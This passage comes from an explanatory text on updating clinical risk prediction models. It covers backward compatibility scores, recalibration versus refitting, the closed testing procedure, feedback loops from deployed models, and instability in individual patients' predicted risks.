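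The two shares and the old accuracy together determine the new accuracy:

new accuracy = C^BT × old accuracy + share corrected × old error rate

In the example, 0.953 × 0.85 + 0.467 × 0.15 = 0.88. The same equation holds for pairs, with C^R and AUROC in place of C^BT and accuracy. If two candidates have the same AUROC, the one with the higher C^R must therefore correct fewer of the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old AUROC is 0.80 and both candidates reach 0.84. A candidate with a C^R of 0.95 corrects 40% of the misordered pairs, and one with a C^R of 0.99 corrects only 24%. The second candidate keeps more of the mistakes that users already know but introduces fewer unfamiliar ones.

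Siddappa and colleagues' results show why C^R can mislead when reported alone. Using emergency department records, they predicted three hours after arrival whether the hospital would admit each patient. They updated the old model in two ways, by retraining it on the same kinds of data and by adding laboratory results. Among pairs in which both patients had laboratory results, retraining had the better C^R, at 0.966 compared with 0.942, but it corrected only 11.7% of the old model's misordered pairs, while the update with laboratory results corrected 34.5%.

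### How many of the new model's errors are new

C^BT can also look good when nearly all of a model's remaining errors are unfamiliar. Suppose a new model makes only ten errors among the 1,000 patients, all on patients the old model got right. C^BT is 840/850, or 0.988, although users will have seen none of these mistakes before. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues recommend a second score, backward error compatibility:

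error compatibility = (patients both models get wrong) / (patients the new model gets wrong)

The score here is zero. In the original example, it is 80/120, or 0.667, so a third of the new model's errors are ones the old model did not make. The score matters most where staff or software already compensate for the old model's mistakes, because those workarounds won't catch new ones.

The following table applies the three scores to four possible updates of the old model that was right about 850 patients:

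| Update | New accuracy | C^BT | Share of old errors corrected | Error compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old model | 85% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrects 30 errors, makes no new ones | 88% | 1 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Corrects 70, makes 40 | 88% | 0.953 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| Corrects 150, makes 120 | 88% | 0.859 | 1 | 0 |

Error compatibility is also flawed, because an update scores higher if it leaves old errors uncorrected. If the original model makes 150 errors, an update that adds five new errors and corrects none scores 150/155, or 0.968. An update that adds the same five but corrects 140 old errors scores only 10/15, or 0.667, although it is clearly better. The score is useful for describing the errors that remain, but it is a poor basis for choosing between candidate updates.

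### Changes in the explanation

Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, proposed a score that measures how well an update preserves the explanations shown to users. It applies to models that list how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The score is the average agreement between the old and new explanations over only the cases that both models get right, since there is little point in preserving the explanation of a wrong answer. In its simplest form, agreement is the share of the most important features that the two explanations have in common. If the old model's top three are age, lactate and heart rate and the new model's are age, lactate and creatinine, agreement is 2/3. Stricter forms also require a feature to have the same rank, or to push the risk in the same direction.

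This doesn't work for decision trees, which explain a prediction with a set of ranges, such as age over 70 and lactate over 2. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) instead measures either how many features enter or leave the explanation or how far the limits of the ranges move.

Whether users benefit from stable explanations is uncertain, and Suzuki leaves the question to future user studies. In the mushroom experiment described earlier, changing the highlighted features did not reliably affect how often people followed the advice. For now, these scores are a reasonable extra check where clinicians read the explanations, but they do not replace counting new errors.

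### Bad luck can look like a new error

All these scores compare a prediction with the patient's outcome, which depends partly on chance. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. The old model gives 100 patients a risk of 25%, and the new model gives them 15%. If their true risk is 15%, the new model correctly leaves them unflagged. About 15 of them will still have the outcome, and the evaluator will count these as new errors even though the new model's estimates were more accurate.

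Now suppose the true risk is 25%, so the old model was right. The evaluator will count 25 new errors and 75 corrected ones, because 75 patients whom the old model flagged did not have the outcome. Accuracy rises in both cases, and the evaluator cannot tell from a single patient in either case which model estimated the risk better.

The outcome rate among all the patients whose classification changed is more informative. If the rate among those no longer flagged is below the threshold, the new model's classification of them was correct on average. In the published counts for the statin guideline change, 25 of the 506 people who lost a recommendation had an event (4.9%), as did 12 of the 215 who gained one (5.6%). The new threshold was 5%, so both groups were narrowly on the correct side of it. Even perfect risk estimates could have produced most of the 25 missed events. However, the numbers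 are small, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Patient pairs have the same problem. If one patient has a true risk of 12% and another has a true risk of 10%, and exactly one of them has the outcome, it will be the first patient only 55% of the time. A new model that ranks such pairs correctly will therefore seem to have misordered 45% of them.

A patient can also lose an alert even though the new model's estimates are better on average. In Siddappa and colleagues' study, some patients had no laboratory results three hours after arrival, and the hospital admitted 22.7% of them. For this group, the retrained model predicted an average admission risk of 33.9%, while the model updated with laboratory data predicted 26.7%, which was closer to the actual rate. Yet when each model was used to list the 20% of all patients at highest risk, the updated model's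 list included only 4.2% of the admitted patients without results, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. A clinician might well object to losing those alerts, but could not argue that the new model's risk estimates were worse overall.

### Missed deaths and false alarms count the same

C^BT gives every patient the same weight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will die. The old model flags 12 of them, along with 50 patients who will survive, so it is right about 12 + 930 = 942 patients. The new model misses six of the 12 deaths that the old one flagged and is otherwise identical. C^BT is 936/942, or 0.994, although the new model has lost half of the correct alerts.

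The simplest remedy is to compute the score separately for patients with and without the outcome. In this example, it is 0.50 for those who died and 1 for those who survived. For the statin change, it is 0.920 (288/313) for people who had an event and 0.924 (2,478/2,681) for those who did not, so the overall score hid no imbalance between the groups. The hospital or guideline body still has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional death predicted.

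Survivors can't dominate C^R in this way, because every pair contains one patient who had the outcome. But C^R is an average over all pairs, so it can be high even when an update seriously harms one group. An evaluator can compute C^R within that group, but this may also miss the harm. In one version of their update, Siddappa and colleagues kept the old model fixed and added a separate term for laboratory results. This could not change the order of patients without results, so C^R among them was exactly 1. Yet the top-20% list included only 7.3% of the patients without results whom the hospital admitted, because patients with results had moved ahead of them.

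### No score is known to be good enough

Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that C^R has no convention for what counts as excellent, whereas researchers have a rough sense of this for AUROC. They don't know what values between 0 and 1 mean in practice or how to compare them across updates, and they did not study how C^R relates to users' mental models. Bansal and colleagues used a game to show that an incompatible update can hurt a team, but they compared kinds of update and did not test a range of scores. No study has measured clinicians' performance at different levels of C^R, so nobody knows whether a drop from 0.97 to 0.94 would matter on a ward.

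An evaluator can establish whether a C^R value is unusual. Ötles and colleagues trained an old model to predict death in intensive care on data from 1,000 patients and its replacements on data from 5,000, then tested them on 2,577 others. When they gave AUROC and C^R equal weight in choosing among the standard updates, the chosen model had an average C^R of 0.947, meaning that it misordered about one in 19 of the patient pairs that the old model had ordered correctly. In one repetition, AUROC rose from 0.805 to as much as 0.855, and at those two values C^R cannot be lower than about 0.82.

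Srivastava and colleagues provide a baseline for C^BT by training pairs of logistic regressions on identical credit data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Each model was right 70.5% of the time, and C^BT averaged 94.5%. They also report an error compatibility of 78.3%, but the other two figures imply about 87%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

A hospital can produce a similar baseline by retraining the old model on its original data and scoring the result as if it were an update. This measures how many correct predictions the training process breaks by itself. A proposed model that breaks no more than that can still be harmful, because clinicians would have to adjust to its new errors.

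## Choosing how much of the model to change

A hospital updating a risk prediction model can keep every predictor weight and correct only the overall level of predicted risk, or it can re-estimate some or all of the weights. Smaller changes need less data and usually make fewer correct predictions wrong, but they leave some faults in place.

### From a new intercept to new predictors

Statisticians developed most updating methods for logistic regression, which adds up a patient's weighted predictors. For a model with q predictors, the sum is called the linear predictor (LP):

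LP = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_q x_q

Here a is the intercept, each x is one of the patient's values and each b is its weight. LP is the log-odds of the outcome, meaning the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. The risk itself is therefore p = 1/(1 + e^(−LP)). Each updating option replaces LP with new log-odds:

| Option | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
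| No update | LP | 0 | None |
| New intercept | α + LP | 1 | Risks are too high or too low on average |
| New intercept and slope | α + β × LP | 2 | Risks are also too extreme or too close together |
| Revision of r weights | α + β × LP + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_r x_r | r + 2 | A few predictors have a different effect than before |
| Refitting | a′ + b′₁x₁ + … + b′_q x_q | q + 1 | Many predictors have a different effect than before |
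| Extension with m predictors | Refitted sum + c₁z₁ + … + c_m z_m | q + m + 1 | The model lacks useful information |

Many papers also call refitting "revision". Recalibration means estimating a new intercept, with or without a new slope. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. The analyst runs a logistic regression on recent patients with the old LP as the only input. With the LP's weight fixed at 1, the regression estimates only the intercept α, which makes the average predicted risk equal the observed outcome rate. If the weight is also estimated, it becomes the slope β. A slope below 1 brings the predicted risks closer together, which helps if the old model was overfitted, meaning it had picked up chance patterns in its development data.

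Recalibration can correct large errors. Elayan and colleagues cite APACHE III-j, a US intensive care model that overestimated the risk of death for Japanese patients more than twofold. Recalibrating it with Japanese data made it more accurate.

The options also differ in the data they require. Recalibration uses only the old model's predictions and the patients' outcomes (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*). Refitting uses every predictor for every patient, which raises privacy problems when several hospitals pool their records. Refitting also requires many more patients. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) suggest at least 10 cases of the rarer outcome for each weight, and preferably 20, in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. At 20 per weight, a model with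 14 weights needs 280 cases, or 5,600 patients if 5% have the outcome.

With fewer cases, an analyst can use penalised refitting, which starts from the recalibrated weights and adds a penalty for moving away from them. A weight then changes substantially only if the new data strongly support the change.

Binuya and colleagues note that when a model is extended, the improvement credited to a new predictor can be too large or too small if the old model is poorly calibrated in the new data. One of the guidance papers they reviewed recommends refitting the old predictors before measuring what the new one adds.

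### What recalibration does to an alert list

Suppose a hospital flags patients with a risk above 15%, and a new intercept lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.5, which multiplies their odds by e^(−0.5), or 0.607. A patient whose old risk was 20% had odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The new odds are 0.152, and the new risk is 0.152/1.152, or 13.2%. This patient loses the alert, and so does everyone else whose old risk was between 15% and 22.5%.

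A shift of this size is realistic. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* (Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues, 2021) studied 6,177 Dutch patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. FRANCE-2, a French model, predicted that 7.4% would die within 30 days, but only 4.5% did. Lowering the intercept by roughly 0.5 would close that gap.

The recalibration leaves every patient's rank unchanged, so C^R is exactly 1. Rounding can change this slightly. In the example, old risks of 3% and 4% become 1.8% and 2.46%, and a screen that shows whole percentages will display both as 2%.

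C^BT usually falls below 1. Even if the recalibrated risks are accurate, the patients who lose their alerts have true risks between 9.7% and 15%, so some of them will have the outcome and count as new errors. All the new errors are missed cases, because lowering the intercept cannot create new false alarms.

The hospital can restore the old alert list exactly by moving the threshold from 15% to 9.7%, but this changes what the threshold means. Among patients with a true risk of 15%, there are 5.7 without the outcome for each one with it, compared with 9.3 at a true risk of 9.7%. Whether to move the threshold depends on why the hospital chose 15%. If the aim was to keep alerts to a number the nurses could handle, moving it makes sense. If 15% was the risk at which the benefits of treatment begin to outweigh the harms, the patients who lost their alerts should not have had them, and moving the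 threshold would preserve the old model's mistake.

A new slope can add alerts at one threshold and remove them at another. With α = −0.4 and β = 0.8, for example, risks below 11.9% rise and risks above it fall. At a 5% threshold, patients with old risks between 4.0% and 5% gain an alert, while at a 15% threshold, those between 15% and 15.9% lose one. At any single threshold, though, a new slope either only adds alerts or only removes them. Refitting can do both at the same threshold because it changes the order of patients' risks.

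Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it has the same effect on an alert list as moving the threshold. This is useful to hospitals that buy their models, because licences may prohibit local recalibration, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. A hospital that can set its own threshold can get the alert list that recalibration would have produced, although the displayed risks will still be wrong.

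### When recalibration changes the ranking

Recalibrating subgroups separately can change how patients are ranked. Suppose an 80-year-old has a risk of 20% and a 50-year-old has a risk of 16%. If the hospital lowers the intercept by 0.5 only for patients over 75, the older patient's risk falls to 13.2% and the younger patient now ranks higher. The order within each age group stays the same, so C^R is 1 in both groups but can be below 1 across all patients. The same can happen when hospitals in a network recalibrate separately and then share one ranked list.

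Recalibrating a model that predicts several outcomes can also change how patients rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues studied a model called M4, for women whose pregnancy does not show on an ultrasound scan. It estimates the probability that the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb or is ectopic (growing outside the womb). M4 has two linear predictors, one comparing failed pregnancies with those in the womb and one comparing ectopic pregnancies with those in the womb. The predicted risk of an ectopic pregnancy depends on both. Raising the intercept for failed pregnancy therefore lowers every woman's predicted ectopic risk, but by different amounts, so some women's ranking by that risk changes.

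In 1,422 more recent patients from the hospital where M4 was developed, recalibrating the model's intercepts and slopes raised the AUROC for ectopic pregnancies versus those in the womb from 0.89 to 0.91. Recalibrating a two-outcome model with a single positive slope cannot raise its AUROC. Recalibration also saves fewer parameters when a model has several outcomes. Recalibrating M4 required estimating six parameters, compared with eight for a full refit.

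### The closed testing procedure

Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues published a procedure in 2017 for choosing between no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and refitting. It looks for the smallest change that fits the new data about as well as a full refit:

1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%, and refit the model on the new data.
2. Test whether the refitted model fits significantly better than the old model. If it does not, keep the old model and stop.
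3. Test whether the refitted model fits significantly better than the old model with a new intercept. If it does not, use the new intercept and stop.
4. Test whether the refitted model fits significantly better than the old model with a new intercept and slope. If it does not, use the new intercept and slope. If it does, use the refitted model.

Each step is a likelihood ratio test. The analyst doubles the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed outcomes are under each model, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra values the refit estimates. With q predictors, these are q + 1, q and q − 1 for the three tests, or 15, 14 and 13 for a model with 14 predictors. Because the procedure stops at the first non-significant result, the chance of updating a model that needs no update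 stays at about 5%.

A statistically significant result can reflect a trivial improvement. For M4, the procedure selected refitting over recalibration, with a test statistic of 20.2 on two degrees of freedom (anything above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level). But refitting improved the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes) only from 0.158 to 0.157. In a large sample, the test can detect differences too small to affect care. Davis, Walsh and Matheny make the same criticism of selection procedures generally, and add that these procedures do not test whether the selected update makes the model accurate enough to use.

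The procedure also does not account for compatibility. For a model with two outcomes, refitting can change the rank of many patients, whereas recalibration changes none. A hospital could reasonably keep the recalibrated model if refitting offers a statistically significant but tiny improvement.

The choice can also depend on which patients happen to be in the sample. For FRANCE-2, the procedure chose a new intercept. Al-Farra and colleagues then repeated it on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the same patients with replacement. For comparison, they did the same with ACC-TAVI, a US model for the same operation:

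| Procedure's choice | FRANCE-2 | ACC-TAVI |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 9 |
| New intercept | 339 | 0 |
| New intercept and slope | 33 | 33 |
| Refitting | 628 | 958 |

For FRANCE-2, nearly two-thirds of the bootstrap samples led to a different choice than the full data did. Bootstrap samples contain some patients more than once, which tends to make complex models look better than they are, so the figure of 628 is probably too high. Even so, the result was far less secure than a single run suggested. Anyone using the procedure can repeat it on bootstrap samples before relying on its choice.

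### Updating machine-learning models

The likelihood ratio tests work because each simpler option is a special case of the refitted regression. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has no list of weights, so it can't be compared this way. Davis, Greevy and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that works for both regression and machine-learning models, described in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019). It balances each candidate update's simplicity against its accuracy and allows for the uncertainty of a small updating sample. They tested it on simulated changes in patient populations and on two models for patients admitted to US Veterans Affairs hospitals.

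An analyst can compare candidate updates by resampling. The analyst fits each candidate to a random sample of the recent patients, measures its errors on the patients left out, and repeats this many times. The analyst then chooses the simplest candidate whose errors are not clearly worse than the best candidate's. Retraining a large model hundreds of times can take a lot of computing power.

Recalibration works the same way for regressions and tree-based models, because an analyst can convert any model's predicted risk p into log-odds and use the result as LP. The options between recalibration and full retraining are less well developed, except for neural networks. *Updating methods for artificial intelligence–based clinical prediction models* (Meijerink and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 articles published up to August 2022, of which 93.6% dealt with neural networks and 65.4% with medical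 images. About half adapted a network trained for a broad task to a specialised clinical one. The most common method, used in 30 articles, was to keep the network's first layers, add new layers with random starting weights and then train the whole network.

The review found little on random forests and similar methods, although many hospital risk models use them, including version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The owner of such a model usually has to choose between recalibrating its output and retraining it.

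### Recalibration compared with refitting

Refitting can correct everything that recalibration can, and more, but it estimates more parameters from the same data. Schnellinger and colleagues tested which effect matters more when updates are frequent, using US lung transplant records to predict death within a year. The old model came from 2,853 patients who had transplants in 2007–2009, of whom 17.8% died. The researchers updated it with each quarter's patients from 2010 to 2015 and tested it on the next quarter's. This period included 10,948 transplants, with 13.2% mortality and an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter.

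| Strategy | Brier score, latest quarter only | AUROC, latest quarter only | Calibration slope, latest quarter only | Brier score, latest eight quarters | AUROC, latest eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.600 |
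| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and the ideal calibration slope is 1. Refitting on one quarter of data gave a slope of 0.02, so the predicted risks were far too extreme. The refitted model had 15 numbers to estimate, and the data included only about four deaths per predictor weight. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model used as a predictor, so those quarters contained no information about its weight. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score but still had no advantage.

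AUROC differed slightly between never updating and changing only the intercept because the researchers calculated it across all quarters together. A new intercept cannot alter the ranking of patients within a quarter, but each quarter had its own intercept, so patients from different quarters could change places in the combined ranking.

Two features of the study limit how far its result applies. First, the overall death rate fell, which is the kind of change that a new intercept corrects, and an AUROC of about 0.6 suggests that a refit could have gained little more from the predictors. Second, no hospital could update its model as quickly as the researchers did. They tested each update on the following quarter's patients, but a hospital has to wait a year to learn who survived.

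Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a much stronger model. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, they developed a score from a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to four later surveys, up to 2023. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated average risk in three of the four surveys. They then updated the score with 250 to 4,000 responses from each later survey and tested it on other students from the same survey.

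With 250 responses, of which 19 to 27 reported an attempt, refitting reduced AUROC by about 0.04. A new intercept gave a better Brier score and AUROC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 responses, AUROC was 0.850 to 0.859 with a new intercept and 0.842 to 0.847 after refitting. The new intercept barely changed which students were in the top 10% of scores, while refitting altered the ranking. The score classified attempts that students recalled from the past year, so the study shows how updating methods behave with limited data but not how well the score would predict future attempts.

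Recalibration does less well when the predictors' effects have changed. Elayan and colleagues simulated this by combining data from the target population, where a model would be used, with data from another population, such as an earlier period or another hospital. In one scenario, the two populations differed in their patients, their outcome rate and the effect of a predictor. When the researchers developed a model on the other population and changed only its intercept, the calibration slope was 0.75. Changing the slope as well brought it to 1.00 on average, but in individual runs it mostly ranged from 0.74 to 1.29. Discarding the other data and fitting a model only to the target population gave a slope of 0.73 and the lowest AUROC of all the methods, although the sample met the recommended minimum size.

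Elayan and colleagues also tested a method that uses both datasets but gives more weight to patients who resemble the target population. It performed consistently across most scenarios, and they suggest it when the kind of change is unknown. Using both datasets instead of the target population alone raised AUROC by 0.03–0.04 at the smallest sample size, but by less than 0.01 at four times that size.

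Retraining can bring clear gains when there is enough data. In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) studied infections after 253,010 surgical procedures at three hospitals in the Netherlands and Belgium. They developed a model at one hospital and retrained it at the other two, using more than 10,000 procedures at each. Retraining improved calibration and also the ranking of patients, which ordinary recalibration cannot change. However, these hospitals had different patients and records, so predictor effects are likely to differ more between them than from one year to the next at a single hospital.

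For a hospital with a few dozen recent cases, the evidence clearly favours recalibration. A hospital with several hundred or more can fit both a recalibrated and a refitted model, then test whether the refitted one ranks new patients better. If it does not, refitting changes the order of patients for no benefit.

### Scheduled and drift-triggered updates

Some organisations update their models on a fixed schedule. Others monitor performance and update only when it declines. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner and colleagues, 2024) describes a "proactive" approach, which tests candidate updates whenever new data arrive, and a "reactive" one, which is triggered when the current model's performance declines or its structure changes.

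Updating on schedule regardless of need can make a model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a population with a constant event rate and found that every updating method left calibration further from the ideal than not updating did. The 2021 school survey is a real example, because the old score was already well calibrated and updating it with small samples mostly added random error. A summary from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes updating on predefined schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental. Researchers there built a system that compares predictions with outcomes as they become available and alerts staff when calibration worsens. Elayan and colleagues cite a national model of acute kidney injury that performed worse when its developers retrained it every year on the previous year's data than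 when they monitored it and chose updates as needed.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked a COVID-19 survival model after every 500 patients, using data from the latest 2,000, and triggered an update if the average gap between predicted and observed risks exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods produced similar AUROCs and greatly improved calibration. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope.

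A trigger can also go off when the model has not deteriorated. Davis, Walsh and Matheny monitored a Vanderbilt model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about 19 flagged patients had to be screened to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to about 136 because the hospital had started using the model for a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was still 22. Retraining would have been the wrong response, so staff should look for the cause of an alarm before they update anything.

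Monitoring only overall performance can miss drift in one group of patients. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, current practice is to maintain a common model for the whole patient population. Correcting predictions for one group would also change how patients in that group rank relative to everyone else.

Checking a model on a schedule disrupts users less than changing it on a schedule. In the lung transplant study, the closed testing procedure kept the existing model in 12 of 24 quarters. But it selected a full refit in five of the other 12, and a full refit disrupts users more than many small changes to the intercept. A hospital can reduce this disruption by recalibrating when needed and considering a refit only at longer intervals, once it has collected enough cases.

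### Retraining on outcomes the old model has influenced

A deployed model changes the data that a hospital will later use to update it. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results that carries a 40% risk of death without extra treatment. The old model flags all of them, clinicians give the extra treatment, and only 20 die. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk at 20%. If the threshold for flagging is 30%, the retrained model will not flag the next 100 such patients. Without the alerts, clinicians may not give the extra treatment, and deaths could return to 40.

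Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. Compatibility scores calculated from the same records are also misleading. Among the 100 treated patients, the retrained model appears to correct 80 false alarms and make 20 new errors. Without treatment, the same change would have corrected 60 false alarms and missed 40 deaths. C^BT does not count the old model's alerts as correct for the 20 patients whose lives they helped to save.

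A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. A retrained model then predicts a 0% chance, which seems to confirm the policy. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital cannot learn this from its records.

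HealthDay (2023) reported a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They assumed that staff acted on a mortality model's predictions, then retrained the model once on the resulting data. With its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model lost 9–39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. It therefore produced more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths.

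The influence can also come from another model. A mortality model lost 8–15% of its specificity when the researchers developed it after a kidney injury model was already in use. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%. A hospital that updates one model therefore needs to know which others were influencing care when it collected the data. The size of the losses depends on how the simulation represented treatment, so these figures don't predict the losses at a particular hospital.

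The model's effect on care can also distort recalibration. If alerts prevent deaths, the observed death rate falls below the predicted one, and a new intercept will lower everyone's predicted risk. Some patients may then drop below the alert threshold because earlier patients like them received good care. But recalibration, unlike refitting, cannot shrink the weight of one useful predictor relative to the others. The problem is therefore easier to manage, because patients stay in the same order and the hospital can restore the lost alerts by lowering the threshold.

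Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians act on a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it and the model then seems to overestimate risk, the cause may be successful treatment. A more reliable check is a trial that randomly assigns hospitals or wards to work with or without the model. Those without it also provide outcomes that its alerts have not influenced, which an analyst can use for the update. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

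The alternative is to predict each patient's risk under a specified treatment, such as the risk of death with and without ECMO. Such a model can account for treatments that earlier alerts prompted. It works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary hospital records, the analyst has to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption is often doubtful in intensive care, where doctors act on signs they never record.

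## Which patients are reclassified by retraining and by new data

Retraining a model changes individual patients' predicted risks even when the patients, their care and the model's inputs stay the same. Adding a data source, such as laboratory results, changes them further, and AUROC captures little of either effect. The patients whose predictions worsen most can be those who have no laboratory results.

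### Why retraining gives a different model

A training set is a sample of the patients a hospital might have treated, and another sample would give the model different weights. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated this by developing 1,000 models, each on a different random sample of 100 people from the same population. One person with a true risk of about 50% got estimates ranging from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people in each sample, the estimates for someone at this risk stayed within about ten percentage points of the true risk.

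Many machine-learning methods also use random numbers during training. A neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them using small batches of patients in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a developer who changes only the seed gets a different network from identical data. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, which standard fitting routines find every time.

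Changing the type of model can also reclassify patients, even when the AUROC stays the same. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, studied 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a leg vein. Logistic regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty that shrinks the weights) and a small neural network all had an AUROC of 0.84. Their estimates of one patient's risk of a clot were 1.1%, 2.8% and 1.2%, respectively, so only ridge regression put that patient above the 2% threshold. Ordinary logistic regression left about 1,550 patients unflagged. Ridge regression flagged every patient, because shrinking the weights pulled all predictions towards the average risk of 19% and none fell below 2%.

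Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same patient different predictions. These differences can leave AUROC unchanged, as can the new errors an update introduces.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often similarly accurate medical imaging models disagree. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In 19 of the combinations, a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between the best network and any other. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

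They also cite a rule of thumb that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each is wrong. By this rule, retraining a network that misclassifies 12% of patients would flip about 12% of its yes-or-no classifications, and half of these flips would be new errors if accuracy stayed the same. The rule requires the networks' combined predictions to be well calibrated, so that when 70% of the networks predict a diagnosis, it is correct 70% of the time. Logistic regression can be much steadier. Srivastava and colleagues trained logistic regression credit models twice on identical data. The models were wrong 29.5% of the time, but their compatibility score implies that only about 8% of classifications flipped.

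### How far one patient's risk can move

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the training sample from that of the random seed. They retrained each of several models 100 times on 500 or 5,000 patients and applied every version to the same 10,000 people. They drew a new training sample for each run in one set of runs, and kept the sample and changed only the seed in the other.

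Two figures were calculated for each person. The first is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the person's 100 risk estimates. The second is the decision flip rate, the share of all pairs of retrained models that put the person on opposite sides of the threshold. Its maximum is about 50%, the rate at which two coin tosses differ.

The table gives their averages for simulated patients with a true risk of 40–50%, just below the 53% threshold. The neural network has two hidden layers and 33,841 weights.

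| Model | Training patients | Range width, new sample | Flip rate, new sample | Range width, new seed only | Flip rate, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 26 points | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 500 | 49 points | 40% | 14 points | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 5,000 | 8 points | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 5,000 | 15 points | 16% | 9 points | 7% |

Overall performance gave no hint of these differences. When the researchers drew new samples of 500, logistic regression was right 73.4% of the time on average and the neural network 73.0%. With 5,000, both were right 74.1% of the time. (Miller and Blume measured accuracy and prediction loss, not AUROC.)

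They describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of a new sample, but their figures support this only loosely. With 500 patients, changing the seed moved the network's estimates over a range less than a third as wide as changing the sample did. With 5,000, the range was about 60% as wide. More data reduced the effect of the sample much faster than the effect of the seed, so at a hospital with plenty of data, the seed may cause much of the remaining instability.

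Reclassification was common only near the threshold. With 5,000 training patients, almost nobody with a true risk below 30% or above 70% changed classification. Miller and Blume found a related pattern in data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients. Because these patients were well above the 7% threshold, the variation seldom changed a decision, though it would still matter to a doctor who uses the estimated risk itself.

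Riley and Collins used the same trial to show how many patients a stable model needs. They refitted a logistic regression on bootstrap samples and compared each patient's new risks with their original risk. With all 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, the average difference was 0.27 percentage points. With 300 patients and 21 deaths, it was 3 points, and a patient with an original risk of 50% could get a refitted risk anywhere from 10% to 80%. Even with 752 patients, the recommended minimum for this model, patients with an original risk of 40% had refitted risks of roughly 20–60%. The minimum is meant to make average risk and calibration reliable, but individual estimates need far more data.

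With a small dataset, holding patients back for recalibration can make a model's predictions less stable. When Riley and Collins trained a random forest on 452 of the 752 patients and recalibrated it on the other 300, the average difference rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points.

A hospital can run the same check before an update. The analyst draws a bootstrap sample from the training data, repeats every step of model development on it and applies the resulting model to the original patients. Riley and Collins recommend doing this at least 200 times. For each patient, the analyst can calculate the share of bootstrap models that classify the patient differently from the proposed model. Riley and Collins add that a model with unstable individual predictions can still improve outcomes across a population, so how much instability is acceptable depends on how the hospital intends to use the model.

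### What retraining does to a list of the highest-risk patients

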